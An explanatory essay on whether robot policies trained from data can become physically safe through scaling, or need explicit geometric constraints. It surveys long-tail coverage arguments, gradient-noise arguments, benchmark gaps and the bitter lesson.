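# Can robots learn to be physically safe from data alone? Scaling, rare cases and explicit geometric constraints

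## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Large neural networks now control many robots and some self-driving cars. Engineers used to write out the machine's behaviour by hand, but they train these networks on recordings of people at work or on practice in simulation. This change has let robots do more, and it has started a dispute about how to make them physically safe. One side expects more data and larger models to reduce dangerous failures to an acceptable level. The other side holds that dangerous situations are too rare and too varied for any dataset to cover, so engineers must explicitly program limits on distance, position, speed and force.

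A small laboratory experiment illustrates most of the disagreement. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner et al., 2025) describes a robot arm trained to pick fruit and balls off a table and put them in a box. The arm learned from more than 300 demonstrations, all of them safe, in which human operators steered it, yet it still struck the table. A written rule to keep the gripper above a certain height would have prevented this. Someone who favors learning from data alone could rightly object that 300 demonstrations is very few. The experiment doesn't show whether 300,000 would have been enough, or whether anyone could have known that before switching the arm on.

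### How a robot learns what to do

A *policy* is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does. For the arm, the input is a set of camera images, the current joint angles and a typed instruction, and the output is a stream of joint speeds. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table, but in this dispute it is usually a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and training sets them.

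*Imitation learning* sets the network's parameters by training it to reproduce recorded expert behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes the simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, as an ordinary regression problem. Engineers collect pairs of situations and expert actions. The network predicts an action for each situation, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from what the expert did, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters until the average loss is small. Tölle and colleagues trained their arm this way. Nothing in the procedure refers to tables. If the loss is squared error, a common choice, a movement one centimetre too low adds the same amount to the loss just above the table top as it does in free air, although only the movement above the table ends in a collision.

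*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase the sum of future rewards. An engineer can subtract reward for collisions, but the robot has to collide to learn from the penalty. Because such exploration can be expensive or unsafe on a real machine, much of it happens in simulation.

Good drivers rarely let a car slide half out of its lane, so recordings of good driving contain few such moments. A policy trained on them by behaviour cloning makes a small steering error, meets a slightly unfamiliar view, makes a larger error there, and drifts further from its training data. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the policy meets covariate shift. One remedy is to let the policy act, ask an expert for the right action in the situations it reached,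 and train again on the enlarged data. A policy can be tested in two ways. *Open-loop evaluation* compares its predictions with a recording. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets it act, so its errors affect what it sees next, and only this kind of test shows whether they compound.

A *robot foundation model* is a large policy that engineers pretrain on varied physical data and then adapt to many tasks or machines, usually with a little further training, called fine-tuning. The arm that hit the table ran on one called π0. Many are vision-language-action models, which take in images and a sentence and output movements. Such models are often *end-to-end*, meaning that one trained network turns sensor input into motion with no hand-written stage in between. In the older design, separate modules detect objects, estimate where the robot is, plan a path and drive the motors, so an engineer can inspect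 what passes between them and insert a rule there. Gammelli and colleagues describe current practice as a spectrum between the two designs, and many real machines combine elements of both.

*Scaling* means increasing training data, model size and computation together. Whether scaling can make a robot safe depends first on what "safe" means.

### Safety as a rate of harm

Safety engineers can call a machine safe even though no moving machine is free of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. What counts as tolerable depends on a society's values and on what is technically and economically achievable, so the limit can become stricter as technology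 improves.

To compare two robots one needs a number. *Failure rate* here means failures per unit of exposure, such as per attempt, per hour or per mile. A bare count of failures treats a spilled glass and a broken wrist alike, so each kind of failure needs a weight. *Definitions and Terminology*, a reference chapter on risk, uses a definition that goes back to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711, under which risk is the expected value of harm. For a robot with several kinds of failure this gives

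risk per hour = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + λ₃h₃ + …

where λ is how often a kind of failure occurs per hour and h is how much harm it does. Suppose a household robot knocks over a cup once in 100 hours, with harm 1, and injures someone once in 100,000 hours, with harm 10,000. The cups contribute 0.01 to the sum and the injuries 0.1. An owner would see a thousand spilled cups for every injury, yet the injuries make up about nine tenths of the risk.

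Both sides therefore spend much of their time on rare events. An *edge case* is a rare situation that the system may handle badly. The *long tail* is the many kinds of rare situation whose combined probability is too large to ignore.

Task success is a different quantity from physical safety. The usual test of a manipulation policy checks whether the goal condition, such as the bottle being on the shelf, held before time ran out. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that a robot can pass such a test after slamming the bottle into the shelf, sweeping a salt shaker off the counter, or tilting a cup so far that its contents would spill. Tests of robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building have the same gap. The standard scores measure whether the robot reaches the goal, how efficient its path is and how closely it matches a reference route, but none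 of them measures collisions, as *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) notes. A robot can also be safe without completing its task, since one that never moves will rarely hurt anyone but will never finish a job. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence about safety unless someone has also recorded what happened on the way to the goal.

### Written constraints and learned regularities

In robotics, physical safety has traditionally meant keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, put it; they add that some dangers depend on what objects are and mean, which geometry alone does not reveal. An *explicit geometric constraint* marks the edge of the unsafe set with a formula. Let x stand for the state of the robot and the things around it: positions, joint angles, speeds. The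 constraint is a function g with the requirement

g(x) ≤ 0

at every moment. A negative value means there is room to spare, zero means the robot is exactly at the limit, and a positive value means it has broken the rule.

| Constraint | g(x) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limit | q − q_max | The joint angle q may not exceed its maximum |
| Minimum distance | d_min − d(x) | The distance d to the nearest obstacle may not fall below d_min |
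| Workspace boundary | z_table + r − z | A ball of radius r around the gripper, with its centre at height z, may not dip below the table top |

The arm in the laboratory lacked a workspace boundary rule. In a simple version of this rule, the table top is at height zero and a ball of radius 5 centimetres surrounds the gripper. When the centre of the ball is at 8 centimetres, g is −3 and the arm may continue. At 4 centimetres, g is +1 and the ball has gone into the table. Tölle and colleagues cover the critical parts of their arm with several such balls and apply the rule to each. A *safety filter* enforces constraints like this by checking a policy's proposed action at run time and altering or blocking it if it would break one.

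A network trained only on safe demonstrations will usually keep the robot above the table too. The regularity it has learned may be a good one, but no single parameter holds the height of the table, so an engineer cannot read the limit from the network, check it, or change it. If someone raises the table by three centimetres, the engineer can update the written rule by changing one number. The network may already work at the new height if its demonstrations were varied enough, but otherwise it needs new ones, and the engineer can only find out by running a trial.

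Written rules have drawbacks too. Someone has to think of each one, the robot has to measure x well enough to evaluate it, and a rule that suits one task can obstruct another. Fan and colleagues give the example of a tilt limit, which makes sense when a robot carries an open cup but must be removed when it slides a bottle into a wine rack. A learned policy can pick up such exceptions from examples without anyone listing them, which is a large part of its appeal.

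### Where the dispute came from

For most of its history, robotics relied on hand-built models. Industrial arms worked well because engineers arranged the factory around them and left as little as possible to chance. Engineers cannot control homes, hospitals and streets in this way. Mobility Engineering's *Will Generative AI Transform Robotics?* reports that after decades of painstaking work, methods for perception, planning and grasping were still far from coping with the unpredictable human world.

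Then language models improved dramatically with scale. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many roboticists asked whether the "bitter lesson" would soon apply to their field. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the pattern in which general methods with more computation overtake systems built on human expertise. *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024), an essay reposted by OODA Loop, recalls that the roboticists' question dominated the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. By then, Google's RT-1 and RT-2 had shown that large-scale behaviour cloning and knowledge from web data could extend what a robot does. *Teach and Grow* (2026) credits that work with making end-to-end scaling practical, and says it is limited by physical coverage, meaning how much of the physical world the robot's data includes. Developers of self-driving cars, including Wayve and Tesla, similarly moved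 towards networks that turn camera images into driving actions.

Roboticists have taken up this disagreement in formal debates at conferences. A workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 debated the motion "Scaling models and data size is sufficient for deploying robots in the real world". In May 2025 the main robotics conference, ICRA, closed with a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published the debate in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data, while Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Animesh Garg wanted a hybrid. Tedrake concluded that robotics will probably need both, and that which of them takes the lead "remains unsettled".

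### Three claims that need separate answers

"Sufficient for deploying" and "solve" are loose words, and the motions built on them bundle together at least three claims about safety:

1. Scaling can bring the failure rate, weighted by harm, down to a given level.
2. It can do so at a feasible cost in data, computation and time.
3. Someone can show that it has done so before people are exposed to the robot.

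Several speakers at ICRA were in effect answering different questions. Tedrake's argument that robustness emerges with enough data is about what scaling can achieve. Billard's complaint that real-world robot data is scarce is mainly about the cost of collecting it. Kaelbling's warning about "systems that work, until they suddenly don't" is about knowing what one has built. Tölle and colleagues object separately that a cloned policy comes with no formal guarantee and that it may need an unreasonable number of demonstrations even to approximate a constraint an engineer could write down. Both objections could hold even if enough data would produce an arm that doesn't hit the table.

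A little arithmetic separates reach from cost. In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data N:

error ≈ C × N⁻ᵃ

The number a is the *scaling exponent*, and a small a means slow improvement. Cutting the error by a factor of ten requires multiplying the data by 10 to the power 1/a. That is a hundredfold increase for a = 0.5, ten thousandfold for a = 0.25 and ten billionfold for a = 0.1. The error approaches zero in all three cases, so enough data would bring it below any target above zero, but in the last case nobody could afford that much data. Scaling cannot reach the target at all if the error levels off above it, for instance because the robot's cameras cannot detect the thing it needs to avoid. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) called such laws mainly unexplored for robots.

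Showing that a robot is safe is a separate problem from making it safe, so someone could accept that scaling works but deny that anyone can show it in time. Suppose that, after years of scaling, a company's delivery robot injures someone only once in ten million hours on average, and that the company tests it for 10,000 hours before launch without an injury. A rival robot that injures someone once in 10,000 hours on average is a thousand times more dangerous. If injuries occur independently and at a steady rate, the rival still has a 37 per cent chance of completing the same test without an injury. An outsider who sees only that a robot completed the test without an injury therefore has little basis for telling which of the two it is. A far longer test would distinguish them, but running it among the public would expose people to the risk being measured.

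*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes this as a gap between capability (what a robot can accomplish) and assurance (the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in it under stated conditions). Explicit constraints are attractive because they could provide assurance that does not depend on counting accidents. Quartey adds that a formal proof establishes something about a model of the world, and experiments must show that the model fits. This applies to explicit constraints too, so a proof that the gripper stays above the table is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of where the table is.

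## The argument that data cannot cover the rare cases

Critics of learning from data alone usually appeal to the long tail of rare cases, which they use to make two different arguments. The coverage argument is that any training set will lack many of the dangerous situations a robot later meets. The weak-signal argument is that a robot can meet a dangerous situation in training and still learn almost nothing from it, because ordinary examples outweigh it. Most of the work on both arguments is about self-driving cars.

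### What makes a tail long

Suppose someone sorts every situation a car can encounter into kinds and numbers them from the most common to the rarest. Let pᵢ be the probability that the next situation is of kind i. The tail beyond rank i is the total probability of all later kinds. A tail is long when this total stays large even though the probability of each kind in it is tiny.

The usual model is the Zipf distribution, in which pᵢ is proportional to i⁻ᵝ for some β above 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. At β = 2, all kinds of situation beyond the thousand most common make up about 0.06 per cent of situations. At β = 1.25 they make up about 15 per cent, so a car that handled only the thousand most common kinds perfectly would still meet a rarer kind in about one of every six or seven situations.

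Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, showed why the distribution of rare cases matters with an example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles on average. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles on average. Engineers test both cars for a billion miles and fix every surprise they find. The first car meets each kind about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car meets only 1 per cent of its kinds, so after the fixes it still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles on average.

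The cars started with the same failure rate and had the same amount of testing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing the failures. Whether real roads have such a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

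Rarity, absence from the training data and danger are separate properties, and a situation can have one without the others.

| Term | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | How often the situation occurs, and how well the system copes | Spilled oil on a dry road |
| Unseen case | What the training data contain | Workers in high-visibility vests, for a car that never trained near construction |
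| High-harm case | How badly a failure would hurt someone | A pedestrian crossing in front of the car, which happens every day |

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses "edge case" more broadly, for anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. He also says that any mistake by a self-driving car without an equipment defect is, by definition, an edge case. Under that definition, edge cases must cause the failures, so the statement cannot show whether more data would remove them. The narrower meaning in the table leaves the question open.

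He uses a lottery to show that how much harm an event does is separate from how often it happens. Someone who recorded the results of a million Powerball tickets would have a fair chance of seeing one $50,000 prize but would almost certainly not see the grand prize, so an estimate of the payouts from those records would leave out the largest one. Severe crashes are similarly too rare to appear in most datasets.

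### How much of the world is missing from the data

Missing mass puts a number on the coverage problem. It is the probability that the next situation is of a kind absent from the training data. The statistical problem of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. For T training examples,

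missing mass = the sum of pᵢ over every kind i that did not occur among the T examples

A developer cannot calculate this directly, because nobody knows the probabilities of kinds that have never turned up. The Good–Turing estimate gets round this with a count:

estimated missing mass = (number of kinds that occurred exactly once) ÷ T

This works because a training example would have been new, had it come last, exactly when its kind occurred only once. The share of such examples therefore estimates how often new kinds will appear. If a log of 10,000 situations contains 300 kinds that occurred once, about 3 per cent of future situations will be of a new kind. The method requires no assumptions about how probable each kind is, but the examples must be independent draws from an unchanging distribution.

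The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cars when it is applied only to the surprises. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. Almost no kind of surprise occurs just once in the first car's log, so the estimate is close to zero, whereas about 990 kinds occur once in the second car's log, so the estimate is 99 per cent. The second car's engineers could learn from their own records that fixing the surprises already seen would barely help.

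Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate missing mass to within a small relative error for every distribution. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though their missing masses differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. These distributions have light tails, however. The Good–Turing estimate is most reliable for power-law tails, where coverage is worst, and there it does become accurate as data accumulate.

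The next question is how quickly missing mass falls. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, answered it for the simplest possible learner, one that stores every example and makes an error only when a new kind appears. A kind with probability pᵢ is absent from T examples with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ, so the expected error is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵀ

which is also the expected missing mass. After T examples the learner has probably met the kinds with probabilities well above 1/T and missed those well below it. Under a Zipf distribution the boundary lies near rank T^(1/β), and the tail beyond that rank is proportional to T^((1−β)/β). Written with the scaling exponent a,

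missing mass ≈ C × T⁻ᵃ, where a = 1 − 1/β

At β = 2 the exponent is 0.5, so cutting the missing mass tenfold takes 100 times as much data. At β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. A company with a million miles of recordings would need 100 million miles in the first case and 100 billion in the second. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on β, which neither Koopman nor Hutter measures for traffic. If the number of kinds is finite, Hutter's formula also predicts that the missing mass will eventually fall exponentially, much faster than under the power law, once even the rarest kinds have begun to appear.

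### From missing situations to accidents

Missing mass is not a failure rate. To get from one to the other, the coverage argument needs three premises:

1. The kinds of situation have a heavy-tailed distribution.
2. A policy handles a kind of situation safely only if its training data contained that kind.
3. The training data arrive at the frequencies at which situations occur in the world.

If all three hold, the failure rate can fall no faster than the missing mass.

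The premise that a policy can handle only what it has seen is true of Hutter's learner, which is a lookup table, but a neural network can respond sensibly to a new situation if it resembles a familiar one. Unseen situations then contribute M × f to the failure rate, where M is the missing mass and f is the share of unseen situations that the policy handles badly. If M is 1 per cent and f is one in a thousand, unseen situations cause one failure per 100,000 situations. People learn to drive in less than 100 hours of training, as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) points out, so they must cope with most of the tail without having practised it. This shows that f can be small for some learner, but not that it is small for any particular network. It may also rise as data accumulate, since the situations still unseen are likely to be the strangest.

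Generalisation also makes it harder to say which situations are the same kind. Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red light, is an edge case for a driverless taxi. The situation occurs in any large dataset if it is classed as "child near the road", but it may never have occurred if clothing and lighting also count. The useful grouping puts together situations that the policy treats alike, but it depends on the policy and can change as the policy learns. Hutter expects such changes to affect the rate of improvement. A company can count the kinds that appear only once in its logs, but how meaningful the resulting estimate is depends on how the company defines the kinds.

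Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied learners that can recombine what they know. They generated artificial data with grammar-like rules that expand a label into a few symbols, each of those into further symbols, and so on down to a final string. Each string is so improbable that memorising strings would be useless, but deep networks learned to classify them by learning the rules. When the researchers gave the rules at one level Zipf frequencies, the error eventually fell with the exponent 1 − 1/β, the same exponent as for Hutter's lookup table. This decline followed a slow initial phase whose length depended on the depth and variety of the hierarchy.

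The coverage problem was now about the rules behind situations rather than whole situations. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the signpost, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data. A network that has learned that the holder of a sign controls the traffic can apply this rule to new combinations of clothing, weather and street, while one trained without examples of the rule may drive off too early. Cagnetta and colleagues chose their rules at random, so common rules gave no information about rare ones. Real traffic is more orderly, which should help a learner, but nobody has shown by how much.

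The other two premises are easier to assess. Data need not contain rare cases at their natural frequency, because developers can search recordings for them, stage them on a test track or simulate them. Koopman objects that tracks and simulators test only what someone has thought of. He adds that the world, and so the distribution of cases, is always changing. If new kinds of vehicle, clothing and street layout keep appearing, old data alone can never bring the missing mass to zero. This is the only part of the coverage argument that gives a reason to doubt that scaling can reach a given failure rate. The rest concerns how much data is needed, since in a fixed world the missing mass keeps shrinking towards zero as data is added.

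Koopman's conclusion is more moderate than the claim that data can never be enough. He writes that safety depends on whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not all of them. He thinks developers are easily a decade away from that point, if they can reach it at all.

### Rare events and noisy training

Finding a rare case does not guarantee that a policy will learn from it. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour hard to trace and correct. The weak-signal argument gives a mathematical reason why learning from rare cases might be slow.

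At each training step, the optimiser uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would improve the objective fastest. Because the batch is small, the estimate contains random error. If the batch includes nothing dangerous, the step contains little or no information about danger.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) calculates how large the penalty for an accident must be when a car learns to overtake by trial and error. An ordinary attempt earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by about pr. When pr is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score better than a careful one. The penalty r must therefore be much larger than 1/p. For a target of one accident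 in a billion attempts, r must be far more than a billion.

If an accident has probability p and carries a penalty of r, the variance of the reward is roughly pr². With p at one in a billion and r at ten billion, accidents change the average reward by −10, while the standard deviation is more than 300,000. An estimate of the average from a sample therefore misses the −10 if the sample contains no accident and greatly exaggerates it if the sample contains one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a learner needs about 1/p attempts on average to experience one accident. They concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learning process. In their design, a learned component chooses goals, such as a target speed or which cars to give way to, and a planner that does not learn finds a path that meets the constraints.

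The large variance adds little to the coverage argument. If p is the probability of an accident and r is the penalty, dividing the variance by the square of the average effect gives pr²/(pr)² = 1/p, so the penalty cancels out. A learner therefore needs on the order of 1/p attempts to estimate the effect of accidents, which is also how many it needs to see one. The calculation assumes that the learner gets information only from accidents. A reward that falls steadily as the gap to the next car shrinks would give it information on every close pass.

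Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, generalised the argument to other kinds of deep learning. They divided the training data into normal examples and a small fraction ρ of safety-critical ones, and compared two estimates of the gradient. The first averages the contributions of all examples. The second does the same but sets the contributions of normal examples to zero. If the contributions of normal examples cancel out on average, and contributions are typically the same size in both groups, then both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times as large, or a million times if one example in a million is critical. The 2024 version describes this growth as exponential in rarity, but it defines rarity as the number of zeros in ρ, so the relationship is the same.

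Liu and Feng also argue that the shape of the tail is not essential. This holds for their theorem, which uses only the total share of critical examples, but the shape does matter for coverage, since Koopman's two cars meet surprises equally often and differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

Their assumption about the size of the pushes is most plausible at the start of training, as they acknowledge. Once a network has fitted the ordinary examples, it makes little error on them, so these examples produce smaller gradients and the noise should fade. The noise would persist only if ordinary examples kept producing errors after the network had learned all it could from them.

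### The Mobileye argument

Many driving situations have several correct responses. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes an obstacle that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. A network trained with squared error would average the two and drive straight into the obstacle. Even a network that predicts both options with the right probabilities never matches a recording exactly, because each recording shows only one choice. The optimiser therefore keeps making corrections that don't improve the network.

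In May 2026 Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published an argument that combines this ambiguity with the long tail. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) constructed an artificial learning problem in which nine tenths of the training examples belong to one common type, whose label is a coin flip between two correct answers. The rest are many rare examples whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each has one fixed label. The learner is a network with one hidden layer and is trained by stochastic gradient descent, with an update after every example.

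Consider one rare example with probability p. In T training steps it appears about pT times, and each time it pushes a particular combination of parameters in the same, correct direction. The common examples push at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total after T steps grows only as √T. The input has d dimensions, and a random push spread over all of them has a size of about 1/√d along any one. This gives

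signal ≈ pT

noise ≈ √(T/d)

signal ÷ noise ≈ p√(Td)

The network can learn the rare example reliably only when the ratio reaches about 1, which requires

T ≥ about 1/(d × p²)

If a network's input has 1,000 dimensions and a situation makes up one example in a million, that situation appears about once in the first million training steps. At that point the signal is 1 and the noise is about 32. After a billion steps both are 1,000 and learning becomes possible, so the network needs a thousand times as many steps to learn the situation as to encounter it once.

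That multiple is 1/(dp), so the weak-signal bound exceeds the coverage bound of 1/p only when p is below 1/d. With 1,000 dimensions, only situations rarer than one in a thousand need the extra steps. A larger input lowers the multiple. Liu and Feng mention images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 50,000 dimensions. At that size, the one-in-a-million case needs 20 million steps, or 20 times the coverage bound. The right value of d for a real network is uncertain, because the noise in camera images does not spread evenly over all the pixels. Whatever the value, though, sufficiently rare cases have p below 1/d.

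Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then extend the result to the whole tail. To leave only a share ε of situations unlearned, the network must learn every kind up to the rank where the remaining tail is ε. Under a Zipf distribution, a kind at that rank has a probability of about ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into the bound gives

T ≥ about 1/(d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

so the unlearned share falls with exponent (β − 1)/(2β). This is exactly half the coverage exponent, and halving the exponent squares the multiple of data needed for any given improvement.

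| β | Exponent from coverage | Data for a tenfold cut | Exponent from weak signal | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 times | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 100,000 times | 0.1 | 10 billion times |

At β = 1.25 the coverage requirement is already very hard to meet, and no fleet could meet the weak-signal requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, because noise would compound from layer to layer.

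### How far the construction resembles driving

Each rare example in the construction has an arbitrary label, which could be chosen by coin toss, so learning 999 of them does not help a network predict the thousandth. Road hazards are related, so a car that has learned to brake for a sofa in its lane has learned most of what it needs for a refrigerator. If a thousand such hazards, each with probability one in a million, require the same response, the network receives a signal about that response once in every thousand examples. With d = 1,000, the bound drops from a billion steps to a thousand. Real transfer will be less complete, and it can mislead when similar scenes require different actions, as with the two stop signs. But the bound depends on the square of p, so even partial transfer lowers it greatly.

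The construction also presents every example at its natural frequency. A developer who has recorded a rare case can show it to the network more often, and the bound then depends on how often the case appears in training rather than on the road. Someone must still find the case first, which takes about 1/p examples, but repetition can remove much of the need for examples beyond that. Liu and Feng's remedies for the curse of rarity include training on more rare-event data, improving generalisation and making critical events less common.

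In 2019, Glassner and colleagues at General Motors in Israel had already replaced uniform averaging with conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over only the worst few per cent of cases. Their optimiser computes the loss for every example in a batch and updates the network only from those with the highest losses. They describe the result as a cautious driver that gives up some performance in common situations to behave more safely in rare ones.

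Selecting training examples by their loss can pick out harmless choices between left and right along with real dangers, because an ambiguous example keeps a high loss however well the network has learned it. Liu and Feng note that defining the critical events is also difficult. They report that existing methods for rebalancing data can handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, but those in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one.

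There is also a problem with the noise term. The hidden units of Mobileye's network output zero when their input falls below a threshold, and a unit that outputs zero passes back no gradient. In the ideal solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, the units responsible for rare examples are switched off for all common ones, so common examples would no longer disturb them. Noise can accumulate as √(T/d) throughout training only if these units stay active on common examples for most of that time. This may happen, since training starts from a network that has not yet separated the two groups, but the appendix assumes it without deriving it.

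Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the resulting limits as information-theoretic, which would mean that no method could learn faster from the same data, but their derivation does not support this. The rare examples have fixed labels, so a lookup table would answer each one correctly after seeing it once. Hutter found that, for a memorising learner, label noise adds a separate error term but leaves the Zipf exponent unchanged. The halved exponent is therefore specific to one training method applied to one network. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, deep networks trained by gradient descent followed the coverage exponent on classification. Those data contained no ambiguous labels, so the result shows that gradient descent can learn a heavy tail at the coverage rate when ambiguity is absent, but it does not refute Mobileye's argument.

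### What language models can tell us about crashes

To show that the problem is real, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla law, a formula DeepMind researchers fitted to the performance of language models in 2022. They say its exponent for data is below 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would take 100^(1/0.1), or 10²⁰, times as much data.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent looks wrong. The exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula is usually given as about 0.28, and it applies to the part of the loss above a floor that more data cannot remove. With 0.28, the same hundredfold improvement takes about 14 million times as much data. That would still be very hard to collect for a company that has to record real driving, but the multiplier is trillions of times smaller than 10²⁰.

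The choice of β is also doubtful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language. But word frequencies in ordinary text are roughly inversely proportional to rank, as Hutter notes, so β is close to 1. With that value and an endless list of words, both formulas predict almost no improvement with more data. Language models do improve, so individual words are evidently the wrong unit for explaining how they learn.

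Even an accurate scaling exponent for language would be of little help in predicting crash rates. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next piece of text, averaged over all the text. A driving network could lower the equivalent loss by predicting more accurately whether people pass an obstacle on the left or the right, without preventing any collisions. It could also stop making a rare fatal error while its average loss hardly changed. The loss is also measured in open loop, so it does not include the effects of the network's own actions, which can lead to crashes in closed-loop driving.

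Cagnetta and colleagues found that when their networks predicted the next symbol in a string, the Zipf exponent of the rules did not affect the scaling exponent. Rare rules still took more data to learn, but the overall rate of improvement depended on the hierarchical structure of the data. They propose this structure as a leading explanation for how language models scale. If they are right, slow improvement in language models is not evidence that a heavy tail is the cause, and the exponent for a driving task could be higher or lower.

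Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells a design that competes with purely end-to-end driving, and the post directs readers to the company's own solution. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also state that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work." They object to collecting more data indiscriminately, and recommend paying attention to the tail, dealing with ambiguity and rethinking how networks learn. A developer could follow part of that advice without any explicit geometric constraints, by searching for rare cases, training on them more often and relying on transfer between related hazards.

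## The argument that scale can be enough

The coverage argument assumes that a policy handles a kind of situation safely only if its training data contained that kind, and that the data arrive at the frequencies of ordinary life. People who expect scale to be enough reject both assumptions. They also distrust the alternative, which is to write the limits in by hand. Their case rests on four premises:

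1. Rare situations share structure with common ones, so a policy can handle a case it has never met.
2. Developers can choose and generate data as well as gather it.
3. Hand-written rules are brittle and limit how well a machine performs.
4. People learn to drive without formal constraints, so machines can too.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds that the same pattern recurred over 70 years of AI research. Building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a method that could use more computation overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search combined with self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and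 the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which means the best method for today's computing budget is seldom the best for a much larger one. He also warns against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which is close to what an explicit geometric constraint does.

His examples measure average performance, such as games won or words recognised, and none involves a rare failure that outweighs thousands of successes. The chess and Go programs also contained explicit constraints, because programmers wrote the legal moves into the software and used search and learning to find good ones. A limit on how close a robot may come to a person is more like a rule of the game than a theory of how to play well. However, a chess program has the exact position of every piece, while a robot has to estimate where things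 are.

### Rare cases made of common parts

Alex Kendall, chief executive of Wayve, which sells self-driving software to carmakers, describes the problem as dealing with "things you haven't seen before". He says in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that no known technology does this better than deep learning. In terms of the coverage argument, he expects f, the share of unseen situations that the policy handles badly, to be small.

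Generalist, a robotics company, released a model called GEN-1 in April 2026, after pretraining it on half a million hours of physical activity recorded mostly by people wearing sensors. When a robot running GEN-1 knocks a washer out of its grip, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, wedge it in a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. Generalist describes these recoveries as well outside the training data. Russ Tedrake of MIT reported something similar with a robot that cores and slices apples. MIT CSAIL says that as the robot's training included more demonstrations across several tasks, it began to make the kinds of error recoveries that engineers had previously programmed by hand.

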